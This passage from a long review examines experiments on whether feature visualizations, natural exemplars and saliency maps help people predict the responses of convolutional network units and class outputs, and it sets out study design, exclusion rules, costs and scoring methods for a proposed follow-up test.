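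The test is still less strict than a choice between covered eyes and a covered muzzle. The program places the patches to get extreme activations, and those placements may not separate rival beliefs about the unit. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs' faces would also choose the copy with the covered collar. The patch is also large enough to hide the eyes and the muzzle together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a patch of fixed size and shape limits how precisely they can cover what drives the unit. A correct answer therefore suggests that the participant found the right region but may not know which feature in it matters.

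Some answers may also depend on what suppresses the unit, as the collar may do, or on how the unit responds to the edges of a patch, and nine maximal references show neither. The missing information doesn't matter when the other patch covers something as important as the eyes. But if a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole photograph, no single patch will lower its activation much, and these small side effects could determine which copy is correct.

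### Five groups of participants

The researchers tested 18 of the units from Experiment I, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each Inception module. They made ten pairs of queries for each unit, or 180 pairs in all. Each online participant judged one pair per unit, so there were 18 main trials. Fifty people took part in each of five groups, which differed only in the references they saw:

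- The synthetic group saw nine feature visualizations, made with the Fourier method and the diversity term.
- The natural group saw nine photographs ranked just below the queries, from a random half of ImageNet's training images.
- The mixed group saw five photographs and four synthetic images. Researchers often look at both kinds together, and the combination might offer the precision of one and the familiarity of the other.
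- The blurred group saw the same photographs as the natural group, but blurred everywhere except in one square of 90 × 90 pixels. The researchers placed this square where it gave the partly blurred photograph the highest activation.
- The last group saw no references.

The blurred photographs keep the important part sharp and obscure the rest. This is roughly the reverse of a query in which the patch hides the important part, so one might expect these photographs to help most.

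Before the main trials, participants who saw references had to answer four easy practice trials correctly, and could repeat the practice if they failed. They received feedback during practice but not in the main trials. The group without references did not have to meet this standard, because nothing on the screen made one answer obviously correct.

### Similar accuracy with every kind of reference

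The two first authors also judged all 180 pairs in all five conditions, to estimate the best that people could do. The table shows both sets of results and the average time online participants took per trial.

| References | Online accuracy | Expert accuracy | Online time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
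| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

(The 67% for synthetic references comes from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 68 ± 4%.)

The group without references did significantly worse than each of the other four groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. On the project's web page, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not support causal understanding "much better than no visualizations".

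The ± values are two standard errors, as in test one. Combining the errors for the synthetic and natural groups gives a difference between the groups of about 0 ± 5 percentage points. This rules out an advantage close to the 19 points that natural references had in the online version of test one, but the test could easily have missed a true difference of three or four points in either direction.

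Participants without references fell 40 points short of a perfect score, and those with references did only about seven points better. Even this small gain may come partly from the practice trials, which only the groups with references had to pass. That requirement gave some people extra training and screened out others.

Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, because the experts, who had designed the task and presumably took it seriously, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The experts also saw the same queries repeatedly, first without references, then with synthetic and natural ones (in opposite orders for the two experts), then with mixed ones and finally with blurred ones. Practice should have favoured the later conditions, but their best score came with natural references. This might suggest a small advantage for photographs, though there were only two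 experts.

Participants with blurred references took the longest but did not predict any better. One possible reason is that the sharp square is as large as the patch in the queries. It may show, for example, a dog's muzzle along with its eyes, and so leave the participant as uncertain as the whole photograph would. The blur also removes surroundings that could help people recognise what they are looking at.

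Natural references may have lost their advantage here because much of it came from incidental similarities, which help little when both queries show the same dog on the same lawn. The trials could also have been too difficult. If people struggled with most of them whatever kind of reference they saw, all four groups would score about the same, even if one kind was more informative than the others. Accuracy did vary far more between units than between kinds of reference, and it tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

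Neither explanation reconciles the findings with the claim made for synthetic images. If optimisation isolates what causes a unit's response, and people can understand the resulting images, synthetic references should have beaten photographs in this test in particular.

### Four rules that ignore the references

Participants without references were right in 60% of trials, so the queries themselves contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well four simple rules would do on the same 180 pairs. Each rule picks one copy based only on what the two patches cover.

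| Rule | Choose the copy whose patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | is farther from the middle of the photograph | 49% |
| Main object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63 ± 1% |
| Variance | covers the more uniform area | 63% |
| Predicted gaze | covers the area people are less likely to look at | 61% |

The centre rule relies on photographers' habit of putting important objects near the middle, and it did no better than guessing. The variance rule compares the standard deviation of the pixels under each patch, which is sensible because the average-coloured patches barely change a uniform area. The gaze rule uses DeepGaze IIE, a program that predicts where people look in an image, and adds up its predictions under each patch.

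The main-object rule needed human judgement, so three of the researchers labelled every pair. In 58 of the 180 pairs they could not settle on a main object, and the analysis used random choices instead. The 63% is the average of the three people's scores. Zimmermann and colleagues report in an appendix that a majority vote of the three would have reached 70 ± 2%. If the vote was right about half the time in the 58 unclear pairs, it must have been right in roughly 97 of the other 122, or 80%. So when a photograph has an obvious main object, leaving it uncovered is usually the right choice.

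The best rules in the table come within four points of the participants who saw references, and the majority vote beats all of the online groups. Combining three people's judgements cancels out some of their mistakes, so it isn't fair to compare the vote with individual participants. A majority vote among participants who saw references would probably beat their average too. The rules' scores are also imprecise: with 180 pairs, two standard errors are about seven points, so a new sample of photographs could reorder the three successful rules.

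Someone who ignored the references and always chose the copy with the main object visible could still come close to a score of 67%. Participants with references scored 17 points above the 50% expected from guessing but only seven points above the group without references, so comparing them only with guessing would overstate how much the references helped.

### Agreement between participants

People with the same accuracy can get different trials right. To find out whether participants made similar choices, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

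κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where *p_o* is the share of trials in which two people agree and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce agreement in 50% of trials and two people agree in 65%, κ is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. Perfect agreement gives 1, and negative values mean that people agree less often than chance would predict. The table gives the average agreement within each group and between each group and the gaze rule.

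| References | Between participants in the group | With the gaze rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| Natural | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Mixed | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| Blurred | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| None | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |

Agreement was highest, at 0.40, between the natural group and the gaze rule. Agreement between participants never exceeded 0.33, so their choices had something in common but also depended heavily on individual judgement or guessing. Agreement with the variance rule was lower, at 0.12 to 0.21, and agreement with the centre rule was close to zero.

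In every group, people agreed with the gaze rule at least slightly more than with one another. They may not have been consciously following anything like it, because the rule always gives the same answer, whereas two people's separate slips and guesses lower their agreement with each other.

The gaze rule is right in 61% of trials because the units tend to respond to things people look at. If a unit responds to dogs, a participant who has understood this will usually make the same choice as one who just finds the dog eye-catching. So it is also too early to conclude that participants ignored the references and left the most eye-catching part of the photograph visible. An experimenter could separate these two groups by scoring only the pairs in which the gaze rule is wrong, about 70 of the 180 here. On those pairs, people who rely on prominence should score below 50%, and people who have learned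 what the unit responds to should score above it.

Participants who saw synthetic references agreed with one another less than participants who saw no references (0.14 against 0.28), even though they were right more often. The synthetic images apparently drew people away from their shared habits, but people interpreted the images in different ways. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people take more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar.

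### A check on the covered photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the network still responds to partly covered photographs much as it does to ordinary ones. They compared the network's five highest-scoring classes for each covered photograph with the five for the original and found agreement for 97.8% of the images. They concluded that the patches had only a marginal effect on the network's overall activity.

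This makes it unlikely that the patches completely disrupted the network's classifications. However, the researchers checked whether the two lists overlapped, and lists can overlap even when several of the five classes have changed. The check also used the network's final output, and a unit in mixed3a could respond strongly to the edges of a patch without affecting the classification many layers later. A more direct check would be to repeat the test with a blurred fill in the patches and drop any pair whose correct answer changes.

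### The MACO study

The 2021 experiment tested only one way of making synthetic images, the Fourier method. In September 2023, Fel and colleagues used the covering task to compare it with MACO, which fixes the magnitude of every wave in the image. They recruited 191 people online and assigned each to one of four groups, which saw Fourier images, MACO images, MACO images with the less important areas made transparent, or no reference images.

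Each participant completed 57 trials, each with four synthetic images as references. The trials covered 19 units in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. All the units were class outputs, such as peacock, broccoli, cowboy boot and computer mouse. Fel and colleagues prepared three photographs per class and used a different one for each network, so no participant saw the same photograph twice.

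Fel and colleagues also changed the queries. As in 2021, they placed one patch where it lowered the activation most. The 2021 study had placed the other patch where it left the activation highest, but with class outputs this was often on the background. In a pilot study with 42 people that used such queries, even participants without references chose correctly in 83% of trials. Fel and colleagues therefore moved the second patch onto an object of a different class in the same photograph, or onto another part of the same object.

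The pilot shows how much the no-reference baseline depends on the kind of unit. With patches placed by the same principle, the baseline for hidden units in InceptionV1 was 60%. People can easily guess that covering the background affects a class output less than covering the object, because a class output responds to a whole, nameable object. This guess is less reliable for the many hidden units that respond to textures or fragments.

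Before the analysis, Fel and colleagues excluded 17 participants who had scored significantly below 50%, which over 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers, leaving 174. If everyone had guessed, only about 3% would have scored this low, but the 17 were 9% of those recruited. Some may have misunderstood the question and picked the copy in which the patch hid the important part. Others may have followed a plausible rule that the new patch placement made misleading. Excluding low scorers raises the average, and it can distort the comparison between groups if more people were excluded from one group than another.

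Fel and colleagues plot each group's accuracy and give the statistical comparisons as differences in the log-odds of a correct answer. The last column of the table converts these differences into accuracies, using a made-up score of 60% for the group without references. The Fourier value comes from subtracting the differences they report.

| References | Log-odds above no references | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
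|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both kinds of MACO image helped significantly more than Fourier images or no references. The transparency did not help, and the estimate was slightly but not significantly lower with it. Participants found the transformer's units the hardest to predict. Letting each method's benefit differ between the three networks did not improve the statistical model's fit, so the study gives no clear evidence that MACO is especially useful for the deeper networks.

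Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between Fourier images and no references, and they conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper models. The estimate of 0.26 is more encouraging than that conclusion, because it is close to the effect in the 2021 experiment. There, synthetic images raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, and therefore the odds from 1.5 to 2.03, a difference of 0.30 in log-odds. Only the 2021 difference was significant. The units and queries differ too much for an exact comparison, but both results are compatible with Fourier images giving a small benefit.

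### Whether MACO changes the 2021 result

The MACO study does not overturn the 2021 finding, because the two studies tested different things. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people learn more about hidden units from synthetic images than from photographs. Fel and colleagues did not test hidden units, and they had no group with natural references, so we cannot tell from their results whether MACO images are better than photographs.

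Class outputs also let participants succeed just by recognising the class, which hidden units often don't allow. Suppose a photograph shows broccoli next to a carrot, and one copy has a patch over the broccoli while the other has a patch over the carrot. Without references, participants can't know which vegetable matters. Someone who recognises broccoli in the reference images will choose the copy with the carrot covered, without needing to know whether the network relies on the broccoli's colour, texture or outline. Trials like this measure whether people can recognise the class in the synthetic image, and MACO images should have an advantage because they look more natural. When both patches lie on the same object, recognising the class is not enough, so results for those trials alone would come closer to answering the question asked in 2021.

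The study shows that how synthetic images are made can matter a great deal in this task. The 2021 result should therefore count against the Fourier images tested, but it may not hold for every later method. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and they recommend using feature visualizations alongside other methods.

A direct comparison would not be difficult. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of reference so that other researchers could add a method later without repeating the whole experiment, and they published their code and data. Researchers could make MACO images for the same 18 units and show them to 50 new participants with the original queries. They would be wise to run a new natural group at the same time, because the people who do such tasks online may have changed since 2021.

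## Testing saliency maps by prediction

Most experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict a network's behavior test predictions of its final output, usually the label it gives an image. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether saliency or occlusion maps for hidden convolutional units help people predict those units' activations. The best substitute is the tests on class outputs, where maps helped a good deal in one task, helped a little in others, and made predictions worse in two experiments.

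### How far a class output resembles a hidden unit

The network computes both from weighted sums of earlier values, and the same backward pass or sliding patch produces a map for either.

A network's class label and a hidden unit's activation differ in two ways for someone who has to predict them. First, a class has a name, so people can guess without any explanation that a network will label a clear photograph of a horse "horse". Experimenters therefore include many images that the network mislabels, to test whether the maps help people anticipate mistakes. Second, the label depends on which class has the highest score. The score for "kit fox" may rise, but the network will still output "red fox" if that score is higher. A hidden unit has no correct answer, and its activation doesn't have to exceed that of any other unit.

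Saliency maps could be more useful for hidden units than for class outputs, because people start out knowing nothing about what hidden units do. They could also be harder to use, because the highlighted part may be a bit of texture that has no name. The results for class outputs therefore suggest problems to expect with hidden units, but the maps still need to be tested on hidden units directly.

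### The nearest evidence on hidden units

The closest result for convolutional units is from the 2021 covering test, where photographs that were sharp only in the most important region helped people no more than ordinary photographs did. A saliency map differs from those photographs because it rates the importance of every region and leaves the photograph intact.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, came closer to testing maps, but in a vision transformer. They studied two features found by a sparse autoencoder, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw strongly activating images with each patch's activation marked, then predicted each patch's activation in new images. The average correlation between a person's predictions and the true values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Six of the 20 new images did not activate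 the feature, and seven of 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these. The correlations show that people could use what they saw, but every participant saw the marked activations, so the study does not show how well people would have done with the images alone.

Other recent experiments on hidden units used whole images and did not test saliency maps. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) showed online participants a cluster of 24 images from one end of a channel's ranking and asked which of two other clusters came from the same end. Görgün and colleagues had 58 people rate how well synthetic images matched a neuron's top photographs and describe synthetic images in their own words.

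### Maps on the image being judged

People must be able to read a saliency map correctly, and testing whether they can requires knowing what the network relies on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers so that they could find this out. They trained four networks, each on a different mixture of correct and random captions, and tested them on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had been relying on the picture rather than the words.

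Fifty people on Mechanical Turk saw photographs, four at a time, with saliency maps from one of these two networks. The maps were made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. People rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For photographs of cabs, one network relied mainly on the picture, but people rated the caption as more important. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

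These maps often resemble edge maps, and lettering has many sharp edges whether or not the network uses it, which may explain some of the mistakes. The 52% covers only 12 combinations of class, network and type of map, so it is a poor estimate of how well people read saliency maps in general. The paper also used the experiment to promote a rival method, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a chosen concept such as stripes.

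Maps can even make predictions worse, as Shen and Huang found in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020). They showed crowd workers an image with its correct label, told them an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five maps of the image: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three masks that left only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image visible.

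In the first experiment, workers were right 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different images, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 images in both conditions and a separate group of workers for each, but accuracy still fell, from 73% without maps to 63% with them. Altogether, 150 people took part.

Most of the drop in the second experiment came from 112 images that the network had apparently confused with something that looked similar. On these, accuracy fell from 84% without maps to 66% with them. Because the other options were random, people could usually find the answer by choosing the label most like the object in the picture. The maps may have distracted them from this strategy by drawing attention to isolated parts. When the network seemed to have judged by only part of an object, accuracy was slightly higher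 with maps (57% against 52%), but the difference was not significant. The experiments therefore show that maps can interfere with a good guess, but not that maps contain no information. People also saw five maps at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them lowered accuracy.

In 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues introduced *HIVE*, a set of tasks for evaluating visual explanations that prevents such guesses by hiding the labels. They used it in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with four heat maps, one for each candidate class, and picked the class they thought the network had predicted. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM and for BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

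| Photographs | Maps | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 69% | 54% |
| Birds | BagNet | 50% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 48% | 36% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 47% | 34% |

BagNet's low scores are surprising, because it predicts whichever class has the highest total in its heat map. People only had to pick the map with the strongest colours, but they often couldn't tell which one that was. People shown a unit's activation map could have the same trouble judging the unit's spatial average, which is also a total over a map, divided by a constant.

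A separate task measured how often people accept a prediction as correct when it is shown with a map. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. A map can therefore make a prediction seem convincing without helping people tell whether it is right.

HIVE had no group without maps because the four options had no labels, so only the maps distinguished them. Scores above 25% show that people got information about the prediction from the maps in front of them, but not that they learned anything they could apply to a new photograph.

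### Maps on other images

If people have learned how a network behaves, they should be able to predict its output for images for which they have no map. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They retrained the network VGG16 to detect 20 kinds of object, then asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs.

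For each new photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training set and the network's result for each. The 12 results were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map made by layer-wise relevance propagation beside each of the 12, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Independently of the maps, half saw a chart of the network's class scores for each of the 12.

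Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). Over 14 photographs, the difference is less than one extra correct answer per person. The charts made no significant difference, and neither maps nor charts affected people's confidence.

Someone who always answered "yes" would have done better than both groups, with 71% of answers right, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 new photographs. Participants could have noticed this tendency in the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine out of every 12. But they seem to have expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct result in 67% of cases, when only 43% of the results were correct.

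Participants' accuracy was 79.4% on correct detections, 46.9% on false alarms and 36.7% on misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the last two, probably because those figures cover only the participants who saw maps. Combined with the 79.4%, they give 60.6% overall, almost exactly that group's score. If this reading is right, the maps helped mainly with the network's mistakes. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they had not balanced the experiment well enough to compare types of result.

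The maps had a much larger effect on which features people mentioned. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or image quality. The maps directed people's attention, but Alqaraawi and colleagues had no independent record of what the network used, so the features people listed with maps may not have been more accurate. Maps can also draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which affect the whole image and have no location to highlight.

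*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) was a larger study, with 1,150 online participants, and gave people more practice. Each participant did one task with two possible labels, over three rounds. In each round, they first saw five training images with the network's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the network's answer for seven new images without maps. They could look back at earlier images, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

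The three tasks called for different kinds of knowledge:

- Huskies and wolves: the network, an InceptionV1, had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't separate by overall shape.
- Foxes: the network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

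For the huskies and foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people couldn't predict them just by recognising the animal. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, and asterisks mark the methods that Colin and colleagues found significantly better than no map.

| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative | 59% | 77% | 56% |
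| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |

The uninformative maps came from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the network. People predicted about as accurately with these maps as with no maps. The benefit of the real maps for the huskies and leaves therefore did not come simply from seeing a heat map, which might have made people study the images more carefully.

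### Where a feature is and what it is

For the huskies and wolves, knowing which part of the photograph is highlighted is nearly enough to predict the model's output. Once people see that the maps highlight snow instead of the animal, they can apply a simple rule to any new photograph. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, but they can still separate an animal from its background. For the leaves, the plain gradient was among the best methods, perhaps because it shows fine detail such as veins and edges.

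Knowing the location helps people much less with the foxes. If the maps for both species highlight the ears, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' size, outline or colour. Colin and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". Fel and colleagues cite the same limitation as a reason to use feature visualizations, which are supposed to show what the feature is.

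Colin and colleagues tested this account by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and on the fox images the regions were very similar for every method. These results fit the account well, but they come from only three tasks, which also differed in their images and training. An experiment that varied only the similarity would be more convincing.

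Colin and colleagues also considered two other explanations for the failure on foxes and found support for neither. The first was that the fox maps described the network badly. The researchers tested this by measuring how much deleting a map's marked pixels lowered the class score. Maps that produced larger drops were not more useful to people, and the fox maps did not do unusually badly on this measure. The second was that the maps were too complex. The researchers estimated complexity by how well each map could be compressed, and found no difference between the tasks that would explain the failure.

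Differences in practice also help explain why the studies disagree. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, people saw 15 training images for the same pair of labels, which was enough to form and refine a rule. Shen and Huang's workers had to explain one mistake at a time, usually with a new object and a new set of labels. Practice alone isn't enough, though, because participants in the fox task had just as much practice. The maps seem to help most when people can study several examples of the same behaviour and the location of the evidence largely reveals the rule.

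How much a saliency map helps people predict a hidden unit's responses can depend on what the unit responds to. A map may help a great deal with a unit that responds to grass behind animals, because people would otherwise look at the animals. It will help less with a unit that responds to curves of a particular orientation if the highlighted region contains several curves along with colour and texture.

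### How to test maps for a hidden unit

The missing experiment can build on the exemplar test of Borowski and colleagues and the covering test of Zimmermann and colleagues. It needs four groups that all answer the same queries.

| Group | What participants see as references | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No references | Nothing | Measures how far people can get from the queries alone |
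| Exemplars alone | Nine strongly activating photographs | Measures what photographs contribute |
| Exemplars with maps | The same nine photographs, each beside its map for the unit | Measures what the maps add to the photographs |
| Exemplars with wrong maps | The same nine photographs, each beside its map for another unit in the layer | Shows whether the content of the maps matters |

The main result is the difference between the group given exemplars with maps and the group given exemplars alone. If the group with maps were instead compared with the group without references, the measured benefit of the maps would include everything people learned from the photographs. The group with wrong maps serves the same purpose as Colin and colleagues' uninformative maps, but is a stricter control because its maps also come from the network. If the correct and wrong maps help equally, people are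 responding to something other than the unit's own behaviour. The experimenter should take the wrong maps from another unit whose maps highlight clearly different regions.

The maps must explain the quantity that people predict, which in most unit tests is the channel's spatial average. All nine maps for a unit should share one colour scale, so people can see which photographs contain the strongest evidence. Each kind of map should be tested with a separate group of people, since Shen and Huang's results can't be attributed to any one of the five maps they showed together. The plain photograph should stay visible, because a heat map laid over it can hide details that people need.

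Participants must see the query images without maps, because a map can reveal the answer. In the invented terrier example, covering the eyes lowers the unit's activation by 2.1 and covering the collar raises it by 0.3. An occlusion map of the terrier shows these effects, so a participant could read off which covered copy gives the higher activation without knowing that the unit responds to eyes. When the choice is between two different photographs, activation maps on a common scale would also reveal the answer. Colin and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary map that only encodes the network's prediction. People using it would score 100% without learning anything about how the network works.

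Occlusion maps can give participants an unfair clue even when the query images are shown without maps. If the experimenter uses the same patch to make the maps and to cover parts of the query images, participants may learn how the unit reacts to the patch itself. The experimenter should use a different fill and patch size for the queries, or also include ordinary photographs.

The choice of queries matters as much as the choice of groups. Nine exemplars of each kind already give about 90% accuracy when the two photographs come from opposite ends of the ranking, which leaves the maps little room to help. Harder pairs can separate "where" from "what". For the invented eye unit, the experimenter could use three kinds:

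- Location: one copy of a dog's face has its eyes covered and the other has its muzzle covered. Maps that highlight the eyes should lead people to choose the copy with the covered muzzle.
- Transfer: one photograph shows a sleeping dog and the other a human face with open eyes. People have to recognise the highlighted feature on a different kind of face.
- Property: one copy of a dog's face has the colour of its eyes changed and the other has its eyes edited shut. Both changes affect the highlighted region, so a map can't show which of them matters more.

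The experimenter would run these images through the network to find the correct answers, and drop pairs with nearly equal activations. If maps improve accuracy on location pairs but not on property pairs, the limit that Colin and colleagues describe applies to hidden units too. If maps don't improve accuracy even on location pairs, people either can't read the maps or can't apply them to new images. To help distinguish these problems, the experimenter could add a few trials in which participants click on the most important region of a reference photograph.

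Finally, participants should have several trials with each unit, instead of one as in the 2021 covering test, so that they have a chance to discover what its photographs have in common. The references should stay on screen throughout, and participants should get no feedback in the main trials, so that they have to learn from the photographs and maps rather than from the answers.

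## Recruiting, scoring and sample size

The proposed test of saliency maps needs participants, a scoring method and enough answers to tell its four groups apart. Zimmermann and colleagues' two online experiments from 2021 (the covering test and the replication of the laboratory comparison) are a good model for planning it, because they published their participant checks, pay rates and the cost of the whole project.

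### Participants and design

In a laboratory, an experimenter can explain the task in person and get many answers from each participant. The 23 people in Experiment II gave 3,680 answers in the main trials, while the 260 people in the online replication gave 2,340. Online sessions have to be short, but it is much easier to recruit hundreds of people for them, and the participants don't need to be experts.

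The experimenter must also decide whether each person sees every kind of reference (a within-participant design) or only one kind (a between-participant design). Borowski and colleagues used a within-participant design, which removes differences in skill from the comparison. Suppose one participant scores 70% with synthetic images and 80% with photographs, and another scores 80% and 90%. Both gain ten points from photographs, but comparing the first person's score with photographs to the second's with synthetic images would show no difference. Within-participant designs require longer sessions, and people may carry something over from one condition to the next. The online experiments used a between-participant design, which suits short sessions but needs more people to average out differences in skill.

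Constant feedback, as in the laboratory, helps people do their best, but it also helps them find shortcuts, such as rejecting whichever query resembles the minimal references. To learn what the references convey by themselves, an experimenter should give feedback only during practice, as in the online covering test.

Zimmermann and colleagues put the correct image on a random side and had participants click a "Continue" button in the centre of the screen after each trial, so that the mouse never started closer to one answer.

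### Exclusion rules

Some online participants click through without reading. The researchers therefore set these conditions for including someone's data, and fixed them before collecting any:

| Check | Covering test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A block of four trials all correct, within five attempts | None |
| Catch trials | At least two of three correct | At least two of three correct |
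| Side chosen | Not the same side every time | Not the same side every time |
| Time on the instructions | At least 20 s (15 s without references) | At least 15 s |
| Time for the whole session | 90 to 900 s (40 to 900 s without references) | 90 to 600 s |

Obvious catch trials are hard to arrange for people who see no references, so for this group the researchers replaced the wrong answer with an image chosen for a different unit.

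The researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed a check and offered the place to somebody else. To limit the cost, they offered each place in the covering test at most three times. They counted 323 online participants and used 250 in the main analysis, so about 23% apparently failed a check.

The catch trials alone are a weak filter, because someone who guesses gets at least two of three right half the time. The practice rule is stricter. A guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of passing each block, and so a 28% chance of passing within five attempts. If guessers learn nothing from the feedback, about 14% of them pass both rules. An attentive person who gets each catch trial right 95% of the time fails the catch rule less than 1% of the time, so an experimenter could add a few more catch trials without excluding many attentive people.

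An experimenter who has seen the results can usually find an exclusion cut-off that makes the difference between two groups look larger. Fixing the rules in advance prevents this. It also helps that none of these rules depends on accuracy in the main trials, whereas the MACO study excluded low scorers. A careful report states how many people were excluded from each group and repeats the main analysis with everyone included.

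### Pay and total cost

Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay US$15 an hour, so in the covering test they paid $1.95 to people who saw references and $0.70 to those who did not. People with references finished faster than expected and earned about $17.69 an hour, while those without were slower than expected and earned about $12.02. The replication paid $1.25, or about $20.39 an hour. Everyone who finished received the money, including people who failed the checks.

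Both experiments and all the pilot studies cost $1,989.06. The 510 people whose data counted received only $750 of that:

200 × $1.95 + 50 × $0.70 + 260 × $1.25 = $750

The rest presumably went on pilots, excluded participants and the website's fees. A study whose design still needs piloting is likely to cost well over twice the pay for its planned number of participants. Without pilots, the replication cost $447, compared with $325 in pay for the participants it kept.

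### Four scores

The simplest score is raw accuracy, *p*, the share of correct answers. The second, *p* − *p*₀, is the gain over the no-reference baseline *p*₀.

The third corrects for guessing. If a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest, then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.5, which gives

k = (p − 0.5) / 0.5

This turns 50% into 0 and 100% into 1. It assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea, which is rarely true when they compare pictures.

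The fourth score, *d*′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory and allows for partial knowledge. Suppose each query gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the references. These impressions vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and on average the correct query's impression is stronger by *d*′. The participant picks the query with the stronger impression. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the participant is right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for *d*′ gives

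d′ = √2 · z(p)

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. For 82%, *z* is 0.915 and *d*′ is 1.29.

The table gives all four scores for results from the two tests. For Experiment I, it uses a baseline of 50%, which is close to what people scored. The 68% comes from the abstract of the covering study.

| Result | Accuracy | Gain over baseline | Corrected for guessing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering test, no references | 60% | – | 20% | 0.36 |
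| Covering test, synthetic references | 68% | 8 points | 36% | 0.66 |
| Experiment I, synthetic references | 82% | 32 points | 64% | 1.29 |
| Experiment I, natural references | 92% | 42 points | 84% | 1.99 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 68% adds 0.30 to *d*′, while raising it from 82% to 92% adds 0.69, although the gains are similar in percentage points. Like odds, *d*′ is therefore useful for comparing differences between easy and hard tests. However, a perfect score, which is common when a unit has only ten answers, gives an infinite *d*′. Also, the *d*′ of a group's average accuracy is not the average of its members' *d*′. For example, two people who score 70% and 94% average 82%, which gives a *d*′ of 1.29, but their individual *d*′ values average 1.47.

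Neither the correction for guessing nor *d*′ removes the effect of what people can work out from the queries alone. In the covering test, 68% becomes 36% after correction, but people without references already have a corrected score of 20%. The problem can be much worse when the baseline is high, as in the MACO study's pilot, where it was 83%. If references had raised that to 85%, the corrected score would have been 70% and *d*′ 1.47, which look like strong results even though the references added only two percentage points.

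A report should give the raw accuracy of both groups as well as the gain. The baseline group should be about as large as the others, because its error adds to the error of every gain. If accuracy is 68 ± 4% with explanations and 60 ± 3% at baseline, the gain is 8 ± 5 points. Baseline sessions are also the shortest and cheapest, so a smaller baseline group would save little money.

### What ten or thirty answers can show

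For *n* independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the margins are as follows.

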